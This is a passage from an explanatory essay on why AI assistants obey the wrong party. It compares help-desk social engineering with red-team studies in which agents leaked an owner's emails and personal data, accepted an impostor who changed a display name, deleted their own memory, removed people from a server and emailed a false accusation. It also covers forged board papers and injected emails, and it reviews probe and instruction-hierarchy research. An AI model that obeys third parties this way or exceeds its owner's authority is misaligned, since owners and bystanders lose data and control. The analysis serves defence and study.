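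Three of the people who explained why they had believed the call from the supposed pay office mentioned that the caller ID appeared to belong to the university, although none of the numbers did. The telephones marked every outside call with an extra prefix, so an attentive employee could have noticed that the call came from outside. The researchers recommended technology that authenticates caller ID, but this would help only employees who look at the display.

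In the bottom row of the table, a threat to withhold pay or start a lawsuit worked no better than the promise of a bonus or a tax refund. This suggests that fear is not essential to making people comply, and that an ordinary reason for the request may be enough. However, the comparison didn't test urgency as such, and a recorded message can't become impatient the way Dr Smith could.

### Clorox and its help desk

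Company help desks are an obvious target for impostors who call with an ordinary request. They reset passwords for employees who can't log in, and those employees can't prove who they are with a password they've lost. The help desk has to verify their identity another way, while a caller who may have a real problem waits on the line.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had outsourced this work to the IT company Cognizant since 2013. In August 2023 an intruder got into Clorox's network and badly disrupted its business. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. It wants $380 million, of which $49 million is for repairing the damage and most of the rest is for lost business, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*.

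Clorox alleges that the intruder telephoned the help desk, posing as an employee, and got what he asked for. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* describes the complaint as saying that Cognizant's staff had to verify callers through an internal Clorox system and notify the relevant people after a reset. The caller allegedly got past the identity checks twice in one day. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Clorox's claim that there were "no authentication questions asked".

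The complaint includes three partial transcripts of the calls. According to Carrier Management (2025), the transcripts allegedly show help-desk staff resetting passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox chose the extracts to support its case, so they may omit details that would help Cognizant.

Cognizant denies blame. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and Cyber Daily quotes it as calling Clorox's own security system "inept". The dispute is partly about whose job it was to keep intruders out. Even if Cognizant's staff did hand over the passwords, Clorox's other defences might have limited what the intruder could do with them.

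If Clorox's account is accurate, the caller only had to pose as an ordinary employee with a login problem. The request was routine and the staff were there to grant it, so in that respect the case resembles the Twente experiment more than Hofling's. But the help desk had a clear rule against resetting a password without verifying the caller, just as Hofling's hospital had a rule against telephone orders. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following the procedures. An organisation that relies on such assurances may not learn that its employees have stopped verifying callers until an impostor takes advantage of it.

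No court has found that this happened. Atkins (2026) reported on 25 March 2026, in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, that a judge had dismissed the claim that Cognizant intentionally misrepresented facts but had let most of the suit proceed. The law firm Hunton explains in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the contract limited the damages Clorox could claim, with exceptions for gross negligence and for obligations concerning data. The court declined to strike out the $380 million claim and treated password handling as a critical security function rather than a minor administrative task. At this stage, a judge considers whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not decide whether Cognizant's staff skipped the checks or whether that amounted to gross negligence.

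## Cases of AI assistants obeying the wrong party

Like help desk staff, an AI assistant gets requests from people it can't see, and it sometimes grants requests it should refuse. Most well-documented cases come from tests in which researchers, company staff or journalists made the requests. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was a real crime, but the public knows much less about what an AI tool did in it.

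### Six agents in a laboratory

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six AI agents and invited other researchers to try to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and a memory that lasts between conversations. Four of them, including two called Ash and Jarvis, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), where it could run any command. It could also talk to people on Discord, a chat service.

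Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, and was therefore both operator and user. Everyone else was a third party. The agents' standing instructions named the owner but gave the model no way to verify the owner's identity. The agents also had some reason to be friendly to third parties, since the researchers began the study by telling them to send greetings to other members of the laboratory.

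The study was exploratory and can't show how often such agents fail. The participants tried whatever they thought might work and often changed their approach after a refusal. Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt, because they wanted to establish that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each.

According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant to serve several people, and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels like Discord. The researchers did not follow this advice, which left the agents more exposed. An owner who followed it would avoid some of the failures below, but probably not those that could just as easily start with an email.

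### Help for anyone who asked

Doug and Mira carried out most of the requests they got from people who were not their owner. They listed and moved files, ran commands and transferred data without involving him. Many of these requests had no obvious purpose and didn't benefit the owner, but they didn't look harmful. When a researcher asked for a meeting with the owner, Doug became suspicious and refused to arrange it, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

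Ash disclosed more information. After a technical fault lost an email from one of the researchers, he complained, said time was short, and asked for a list of recent messages to help sort out the problem. Ash sent him a file with the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of messages, Ash sent him nine emails that were also unrelated to him.

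The researcher never claimed to be Ash's owner. Even if his account of the lost email had been true, it would have entitled him at most to his own messages. Ash therefore did not mistake him for a principal, so this looks like misplaced obedience. It resembles the Twente experiment with the office keys, in which a claim to authority made no significant difference.

The case also fits Karp's definition of a confused deputy, since Ash used its access to a mailbox on messages that someone else had chosen. The formal definition by Rajani and his co-authors doesn't apply, because it concerns files that an attacker changes, and this attacker only read messages. Ash also differs from Hardy's compiler, which had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Ash had the names of its owner and the person asking, and could have compared them.

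The researchers had planted personal details in the mailbox of Jarvis's fictional owner. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked for the Social Security number in one of the emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied everything, including the number, bank details and medical information. The same person wanted the same data both times, so the refusal must have depended on how sensitive the request sounded. A rule about who could read the mailbox would have stopped both requests.

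One episode suggests that the agents could tell an owner from an outsider when the two directly conflicted. A researcher complained that Ash had published his name without his consent, and rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash deleted names from its memory files and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. After more than an hour, Ash's owner, Chris, told it to stay, and Ash agreed immediately. By then it had given an outsider a good deal of control over itself without asking Chris. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents like these tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully.

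### The impersonated owner

Discord users can change their display names at any time, but each account has a permanent ID. After Ash had refused several suspicious requests, one researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the ID had not changed and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". In that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions from it. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages, without checking further. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files containing its memory, tool settings and character description. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

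Ash was wrong about who was speaking. The real Chris was entitled to wipe his own agent, so Ash would have been right to obey if the request had come from him. The clerk who takes a call from someone claiming to be the finance director is in the same position, and a display name is even easier to fake than a director's confident manner.

Unlike a human clerk, though, Ash failed to recognize the impostor as soon as the conversation moved to another channel. A clerk who had caught an impostor in the morning would be suspicious if somebody made the same request from another telephone that afternoon. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but is harder to do for an agent that works across many services.

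Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before and failed. A single refusal does not show that an assistant will keep refusing, because an attacker can usually try again.

After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to pose as Chris and invented an emergency, telling Ash that a named person was threatening him and others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It also tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there was suspended. Members of the laboratory were asking about the message within minutes, and an accusation that people have read is harder to undo than the deletion of an agent's files.

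An outsider could also control Ash without impersonating anyone. Ash had agreed to help a researcher write rules for the Discord server, and kept a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher kept rewriting the ones it refused until it had complied with all of them. It removed people from the server, including members of the research team, and sent another agent messages intended to make that agent shut down.

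This is close to the altered company wiki in OpenAI's Model Spec, except that Ash's owner had never told it to follow the document. It is also the case most like Tymshare's, because Ash had permission to remove people from the server and an outsider supplied the names. Ash combined the two, much as the operating system had combined the compiler's licence with the name BILL.

### What the agents refused

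Shapira and colleagues describe several attacks that failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread malicious instructions to other agents, hiding them in encoded text and in an image. The researcher also wrote messages that imitated system settings and official tags to make the agent's safety rules appear to be switched off. The agent rejected every attempt, including more than 14 variations on the false tags. One might have expected the imitations to work better, since a language model receives its real role tags in the same sequence as everything else.

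Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed its owner's private emails, refused to alter them in storage. These requests had features that people commonly associate with attacks, unlike a request to list recent emails or move a file.

So the agents seem to have been better at recognising dangerous requests than at recognising people without authority. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment may have been protected in the same way. This protection is not much help against a request that doesn't look dangerous, such as a false change of bank details.

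Doug and Mira also resisted a more direct deception. A researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents recognised this as social engineering. They then checked with Andy on Discord, and when he confirmed his identity, they took this as proof. They were right, but an impostor who controlled Andy's Discord account would have given the same answer.

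The impostor who succeeded dealt with a Kimi agent and the one who failed with two Claude agents, but the impostors also used different channels and told different stories, so the difference in outcome may not be due to the models. Agents with the same model could also behave differently. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the request, and Mira announced that it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher, but the researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files.

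### The shopkeeper and the board

Anthropic's own staff had been playing similar tricks on an AI shopkeeper. The company's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from the firm Andon Labs. In the second phase, Claudius used two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had not specially trained either model to run a shop or given it extra defences against manipulation.

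Claudius held a staff vote to name another AI agent that was going to supervise it as chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to give the post back to the agent they had chosen.

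Claudius made two errors here, and only the first involved deception. It took one colleague's word for what many people wanted, although the colleague was entitled to cast only one vote. In this respect the colleague was like the false supplier. Claudius made the second error without being persuaded, when it treated a vote about a name as an appointment.

Claudius could also benefit from believing its customers. It was about to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance when an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the supervising agent cancelled the plan. The employee was right, and an assistant that refused to believe anything its customers told it would have missed the correction, so the difficulty is deciding which claims to check. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful.

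Later, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the shop in their own newsroom. The newspaper reported that one reporter gave Claudius forged company papers, including the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to these papers, the board had suspended the supervising agent's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the supervising agent, which eventually accepted it too, and the goods became free.

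The forged papers appeared to come from a board, which ranks above the chief executive in any ordinary company. Genuine board minutes would have been a good reason to change the prices, and a human shop manager might well have obeyed them. But a manager would probably have known whether the company had a board and who sat on it. Claudius had only the papers to go on, and they came from a customer who wanted free goods.

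### An email that claimed permission

In 2025, outside security researchers told OpenAI about an email attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time in its test, in which the user asked ChatGPT to search the day's emails for information about a process concerning new employees.

The attacker's email resembled ordinary office correspondence. In it, the attacker asked for an employee's personal details to be sent to an outside destination and falsely claimed that the assistant was already authorised to do this. Only a principal could have authorised it, and the attacker was a third party. The assistant could have known that the email came from an outsider and still have believed what it said about what the user or the company allowed.

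The 50% success rate is for one email combined with one user request, so it does not apply to such attacks in general, and OpenAI has changed its models since. The rate is high for that combination, because an attacker could have expected to get data from about half the users who received that email and made that request.

This attack involves both older problems. The assistant had ambient authority to read the mailbox and send information out, and the attacker told it the kind of lie about authority that might work on an employee.

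The table compares these cases. The last column is a judgment about which precedent each case most closely matches, and some cases have features of more than one.

| Case | Who had authority | What the assistant relied on | Permission it used | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 email records | Ash's owner | An urgent complaint | Reading the mailbox and sending files | Office keys at Twente |
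| Impersonated owner | Ash's owner | Display name and tone | Changing its own files and settings | The false finance director |
| Editable rules | Ash's owner | A document linked in its memory | Removing people from the server | Hardy's compiler |
| Claimed vote | The people running the shop | One employee's word | Announcing the result | The false supplier |
| Forged board papers | The people running the shop | Official-looking documents | Setting prices | The false finance director |
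| Email to ChatGPT | The user | A false claim of authorisation | Reading mail and sending data | Hardy's compiler and the false director |

An outsider could easily produce everything in the third column. In the impersonation case, Ash had used better evidence, the permanent ID, shortly before it relied on the display name.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. In its *Security Incident Update* the next day, Binance said an attacker might have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals. It said it had found no sign that its wallets' private keys had leaked, and it did not mention AI.

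Binance's longer account, published on 3 November, did mention an AI tool. The company's list of the attackers' techniques included fake recruitment interviews and "compromised internal AI tooling" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

The campaign began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded a malicious version. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and about others on the team that developed its wallets. In September a second engineer applied for what seemed to be a job at another company. The engineer had a video meeting with the supposed chief executive and received a test assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software failed to detect.

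According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the attackers next used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers on 20 October. Nine days later they ran a malicious script from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. Binance got about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen.

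The engineers were victims of social engineering, but unlike the caller who deceived Hofling's nurses, the false employer claimed no authority over anything at Binance. The engineer who took the test believed it was a private matter between an applicant and a possible employer, and had no reason to consider whether Binance's managers would have approved the request. A callback to a manager at Binance would have exposed the danger, but few people looking for another job would make one.

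It is unclear whether the AI tool acted as a deputy for the wrong party. It did if the attackers typed instructions into it from the engineer's account and it carried them out with permissions that gave it access to the wallet developers' computers. It may have had no way to detect this, since it was supposed to obey that account. But according to Greig, the attackers were also able to replace legitimate tools with malicious ones. If they tampered with the AI tool's software and used it to deliver malicious code, the language model may not have followed anybody's instructions, and the theft would not be a case of principal confusion.

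The published accounts leave out which tool it was, what permissions it had and what the attackers did with it, so it is impossible to tell which cue, if any, the tool relied on.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a company that makes software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, argues that the AI tool makes the case new because every other step was conventional and needed no AI model. He calls it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. He also says the attackers exploited, among other things, an overly broad deployment permission. If he is right about that, Binance had a problem similar to Tymshare's, whatever the AI tool did.

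The FBI blames the theft on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement. Binance has hired a security company to review the incident and check its own findings. The review may explain how the attackers used the tool.

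## Why assistants mistake whom they serve

When an assistant obeys a stranger, it may have mistaken the stranger for its user, or it may have learned to follow instructions no matter who wrote them. Researchers can't tell which from a log of its actions, so they have started to study what happens inside the models. Their results are also evidence about whether such an assistant is more like Hardy's compiler or a deceived employee.

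### Style and the role tag

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models misidentify the speaker because they infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which contains information about the token and its context. If a model keeps track of who wrote each part of a text, its hidden states should contain traces of that information.

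Ye and colleagues looked for the traces with a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. To train it, they took passages of web text that had no particular speaker and put each one under five different tags: the operator's instructions, the user, a tool, the model's private reasoning, and the model's answer. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only what the tag itself did to the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text under the user tag nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise questions and requests without learning anything about tags.

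They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the probe rated the model's reasoning 85% likely to be reasoning, on average, and rated the user's questions and the model's answers 5% likely or less. After the researchers deleted every tag, the figure for the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, it was 85%, and the probe rated the reasoning only 2% likely to be the user's text. The probe measures a tag's effect inside the model, so writing that resembles reasoning must have nearly the same effect as the reasoning tag, and a larger effect than a tag that conflicts with it.

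An assistant that opens email faces a different mismatch, where text under the tool tag sounds like a user. To imitate this, the researchers moved the users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool tag. In all four models tested, the probe still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and no more than 20% of coming from a tool.

The researchers then tested whether this affects what an agent does by asking one to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outsider. The command was always the same, but they varied the text around it in 212 ways, which changed how much the command resembled a user's text to the probe. They measured this resemblance before the agent had written anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the quantile where the command looked least like a user's text and 70% of the time in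 the quantile where it looked most like it.

In an experiment with another kind of attack, rewording the text while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. A person convinced by the argument would probably have been convinced by either version.

None of this quite proves that confusion about roles causes the obedience. The usual test would be to change the model's internal representation of who is speaking and see whether its behaviour changes too. Ye, who posts on a discussion forum as charlescye, reports that early attempts at this looked good but were not robust. Ye's case for a causal link rests on the design of the experiment. The command never changed, so if role confusion is not the cause, some third factor must explain why certain surroundings raised both the probe's score and the rate of obedience. Ye argues that any realistic third factor would be the role itself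 or a component of it.

In training, the user tag marks text that the user wrote and also text that the model should act on. The probe learned the combined effect of the tag, so a high score could mean that the model treats the text as written by the user, or just that it treats the text as something to act on. The second would be misplaced obedience, and the experiment can't distinguish it from a mistake about the author.

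Some failures that involve no attacker suggest that assistants really do mistake who wrote a piece of text. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude sometimes writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, and later treats it as an instruction from the user. An assistant that needs the user's permission for a payment could in effect give itself that permission.

The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the largest open models have trillions. Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways of resisting an injection. A model can recognise that the text came from a tool and has no authority, or it can recognise a familiar type of attack. The second way fails against new types of attack. This could be why the laboratory agents in the previous section kept rejecting imitation system tags, while one of them fell for a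 changed display name.

### A goal that only looked right in training

The rival explanation is that the assistant has learned the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. Langosco and colleagues described this in 2022 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The system acts as if it is pursuing a goal but earns little of the intended reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other kinds of learning.

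One example from Shah and colleagues involves an agent that followed the wrong party. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, where the correct order changed from game to game. During training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent did well by following it. They then replaced the expert with a partner that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and lost points at sphere after sphere, even though it could observe its score. Training had rewarded only the correct order, but while the partner was an expert, following it produced the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order.

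Something similar could happen to an AI assistant. If nearly all the instructions in its training came from legitimate users, then "help the user" and "do what instruction-like text says" earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the first. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the assistant began reading mail from strangers. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. It was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it behaved as if its goal was to be informative, even when the information was harmful.

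Today's assistants may have learned to obey any text that looks like an instruction, but this is still a conjecture. The argument also depends on how rare instructions from strangers are in training, and developers now deliberately train models on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions.

Shah and colleagues attribute a failure to a misgeneralized goal only if the system can pursue the intended goal in the new situation. This condition helps to separate the two explanations. An assistant that obeys a stranger would meet it if the assistant can tell the stranger from its user. Otherwise the assistant lacks an ability it needs, and its failure is of another kind.

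So the explanations predict different behaviour from an assistant that has correctly identified a stranger. If role confusion is the whole problem, the assistant would treat the stranger's instruction as information and carry on with its task, but if it has learned to obey instruction-like text, it would obey. The second possibility is more worrying because better models may not solve the problem by themselves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a system's understanding of the world can make matters worse when its goal is wrong, because the system plans more competently towards that goal.

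### Shortcuts in small models

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of what models learn about roles. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 2,300 examples. In each example, the operator's message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's message could be read either as material for the task or as a separate instruction. The correct response was always to treat it as material. After this training, the model resisted attacks much better.

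Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the two messages. A model that had learned to follow the operator should have responded differently, but this one mostly gave the same output as before. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared. In training, this rule had always produced the same output as the intended one.

Adding exchanged examples to the training largely removed this shortcut, and the model's success rate against one set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%. But the researchers soon found another shortcut, as the model now gave special weight to whatever came nearest the start of the text. When they put a few harmless general sentences before the operator's main instruction, its performance in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. They expect that patching shortcuts one at a time would never end.

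They also tried making the boundary between roles easier to detect by leaving a gap in the numbers that record each token's position. With the original training examples, this raised the 33% to 62%, though it slightly lowered the score on another set of attacks.

An experiment with a larger model, GPT-3.5, suggests that training against attacks can even make a model less sensitive to roles. The researchers inserted a sentence telling the model to drop its restrictions into either the user's message or the operator's. Only the operator had the right to lift the restrictions. The original model refused 100% of requests when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the operator's. After training on data meant to teach it which instructions outrank others, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. The model had learned to refuse that kind of sentence from anyone, which could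 be mistaken for security.

These results show that fixed pairings of role and task can teach a model the wrong rule, which the goal explanation requires. They don't show whether the model failed to detect the roles or detected them but didn't use them, since its output would be the same in both cases. The models are old and small, and every conflict was between an operator and a user.

### Models that have the information and obey anyway

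In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave three models conflicting instructions from an operator and a user, then read the reasoning the models wrote before each wrong answer. They sorted the failures by the first error. A model could overlook a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and then give an answer that violated it.

All three happened, in proportions that depended on the model and the task. When the instructions were close together, Qwen3.6, a Chinese open model, mostly ranked them wrongly. As the researchers put more unrelated exchanges between the instructions, up to eight, it increasingly overlooked the operator's instruction. In tests with protected information, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures were of the third kind. In one, the operator had given the model a secret code that must not appear in its answers.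 The model noted this in its reasoning, then restated the operator's instructions as a computer program that included the secret code.

Role confusion can't easily explain a failure like that. But Kariyappa and Suh's category of wrong ranking includes cases where the model attributes an instruction to the wrong source, so part of that category may be role confusion. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model computes. The study does not show what a model does once it has identified a stranger, because users and operators are both principals.

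*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The researchers ran eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, through simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which some tool results contained an attacker's instructions. They then trained a probe to detect from a model's hidden state before it responded whether the latest tool result contained such an instruction.

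The probes worked well even on kinds of task and attack that were absent from their training. Given one case with an injected instruction and one without, they ranked the pair correctly 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On attacks that the researchers had revised until they succeeded, the probes scored 99% or more for both models tested. So a model's hidden states can contain a clear sign of an injected instruction even when the model obeys it. Dong and colleagues call this the knowledge–action gap.

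The researchers examined 634 turns in which the probe had detected an injection. In one common type of failure, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the risk. In another, the reasoning identified the risk, but this did not affect what the model did next. The researchers also tried inserting a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 34.6% to zero, while its success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%. The model was evidently able to resist the attacks but often failed to do so without the warning.

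This is hard to reconcile with a purely perceptual explanation, but it does not refute Ye and colleagues, because one probe estimates which role the model assigns to a piece of text and the other estimates whether the text includes an injected instruction. A hidden state could encode that part of a tool result is odd and still represent that part as the user's words. An outside classifier can also extract information that the model never uses.

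Dong and colleagues tried to find out what their probes detected by measuring how strongly each model favoured various statements about its situation. For two of the eight models, the statement that best matched the probe was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. That is fairly close to recognising an instruction from someone without authority. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the closest match was a statement about the risk that injected instructions would influence their own next step. With only eight models this may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if resistance depends on a model connecting that risk to what it does next.

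Both explanations are therefore probably right about some failures, and the cases in the previous section divide in a similar way. Ash gave 124 email records to a researcher who never claimed to be its owner, which fits a learned tendency to do what it is asked. Ash did mistake who was speaking when it accepted an impostor as Chris, but Ye and colleagues measured a different confusion. Role tags separate users from tools, so they could not have shown Ash which of two people on Discord was Chris. The forged board papers that fooled the AI shopkeeper fit neither explanation, because an assistant can know who gave it a document and still believe what the document says.

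### An inherently confusable deputy

Security agencies and companies have drawn different lessons from the two precedents. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the case for the confused deputy in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. David C wrote the essay because many web security specialists were confusing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

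In that older attack, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types something the database will treat as part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never execute the text. David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to favour instructions over data, or marking the data clearly, adds a distinction that is not inherent in the technology.

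David C therefore suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, for example by having the compiler use one authority for its own records and another for the customer's file. David C thinks a language model can't be fixed, so designers should assume that it will sometimes obey an attacker and limit the damage when it does. If a business can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that job.

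The argument is right about how the models are designed but leaves out much of what they learn. The probes show that models learn to distinguish internally between roles, and between tool results with and without injected instructions. Unlike a database's guaranteed separation of commands from data, these distinctions are only tendencies. An attacker who can keep trying will look for cases where they fail, so David C's practical advice is sound even if the claim that the risk "can't be mitigated" is too strong.

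The deputy comparison also describes the damage better than the cause. Hardy's compiler interpreted the customer's request correctly and never mistook the name BILL for an instruction, but it had no way to specify whose authority it was using. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, traces the difference to what the user intended. In the classical case it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving, whereas the agent in the study serves one user throughout but can't reliably determine whether that user wanted it to fetch a page or to follow the page's instructions.

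### An employee under pressure

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the case for social engineering as a precedent. Early attacks were often bare commands planted on a web page, and models frequently followed them. As models got better at ignoring these commands, attackers turned to plausible stories, such as an office email that falsely claims authorisation. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that a filter trying to detect them faces the same problem as one trying to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

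OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer wants refunds to go to customers who deserve them, but some people who contact the employee lie or make threats. A sensible employer gives the employee rules, expects customers to deceive the employee sometimes, and has the payment system cap refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position should have, then building those controls for the agent.

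Other evidence suggests that models, like people, can be swayed by status. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models responded more to claims of authority and expertise than to the formal markers meant to set priorities. Such a model would be vulnerable to an impostor who sounds like a finance director.

The Decoder had already objected to this comparison when OpenAI used it in an earlier announcement about its browser agent. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, which people can learn to guard against, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that only the developer can repair. The Decoder thinks OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that failures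 are acceptable in agents because people also fall for scams.

One of OpenAI's examples supports the technical half of this objection. A user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office message, but after coming across a planted email, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. It is hard to imagine even a tired or trusting human secretary doing that. The experiment with the reworded attack also supports this half of the objection.

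The half about responsibility is weaker, at least against the 2026 essay, whose advice is that a system's designers should limit the damage without relying on users to spot the deception. Training employees does not solve the human side of the problem either. At Twente, more than a third of warned employees still handed over their keys.

Even if developers completely fixed the technical flaw, a convincing lie like the message about the $4,800 could still fool the assistant, as it could fool a clerk.

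### Borrowed permissions and injected text

Some of the disagreement comes from using "confused deputy" for two different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates them. It starts with a list of authenticated sources, which are the people and systems whose identity the agent's software has established, and a set of permissions. The pair (user, calendar), for example, is in the set if that user may use that calendar.

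In their strict sense, a confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user wants a resource that the agent is allowed to use but the user isn't, and the agent uses it for the user anyway. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, it uses its greater permissions on the employee's behalf.

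Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by two conditions: an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to the agent's action, and the action does not serve the task the user set. The second condition is needed because users often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, for example when they ask it to cook from a recipe on a website.

| Situation | Is the author authenticated? | Does the action serve the user's task? | Siu and colleagues' verdict |
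|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for everyone's salaries | Yes | Yes | Confused deputy |
| An email tells an agent that is summarising mail to send out customer data | No | No | Indirect prompt injection |
| A recipe gives the oven temperature | No | Yes | Legitimate |
| A recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use | No | Yes | Violation, because only the user may choose the card |

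Hardy's customer belongs in the first row because he was a legitimate user of the compiler but had no permission to write to BILL. Forged web browser requests are more like the second, because the malicious page had no standing with the bank. Karp's one-line definition and David C's use of the term cover both cases, but the distinction matters in practice. The agent can identify the employee who made the salary request, so it could handle the request correctly by checking that employee's permissions. With an injected instruction, the agent first has to detect that someone else wrote the instruction.

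The last row exposes a flaw in the framework. Siu and colleagues say in their discussion that letting the website choose the card is a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but their formal definition of a secure action allows it. The definition requires the action to serve the task. It also requires that either each instruction behind the action comes from an authenticated source or the action serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so who gave the instruction never affects the result.

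The message about the $4,800 falls into this gap. The firm wants to pay the supplier, but an outsider has chosen where the money goes. Whether the payment serves the firm's task depends on whose account it is. The framework assumes an ideal judge who knows such things. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this judge is a specification, not something engineers can already build.

### How assistants differ from employees

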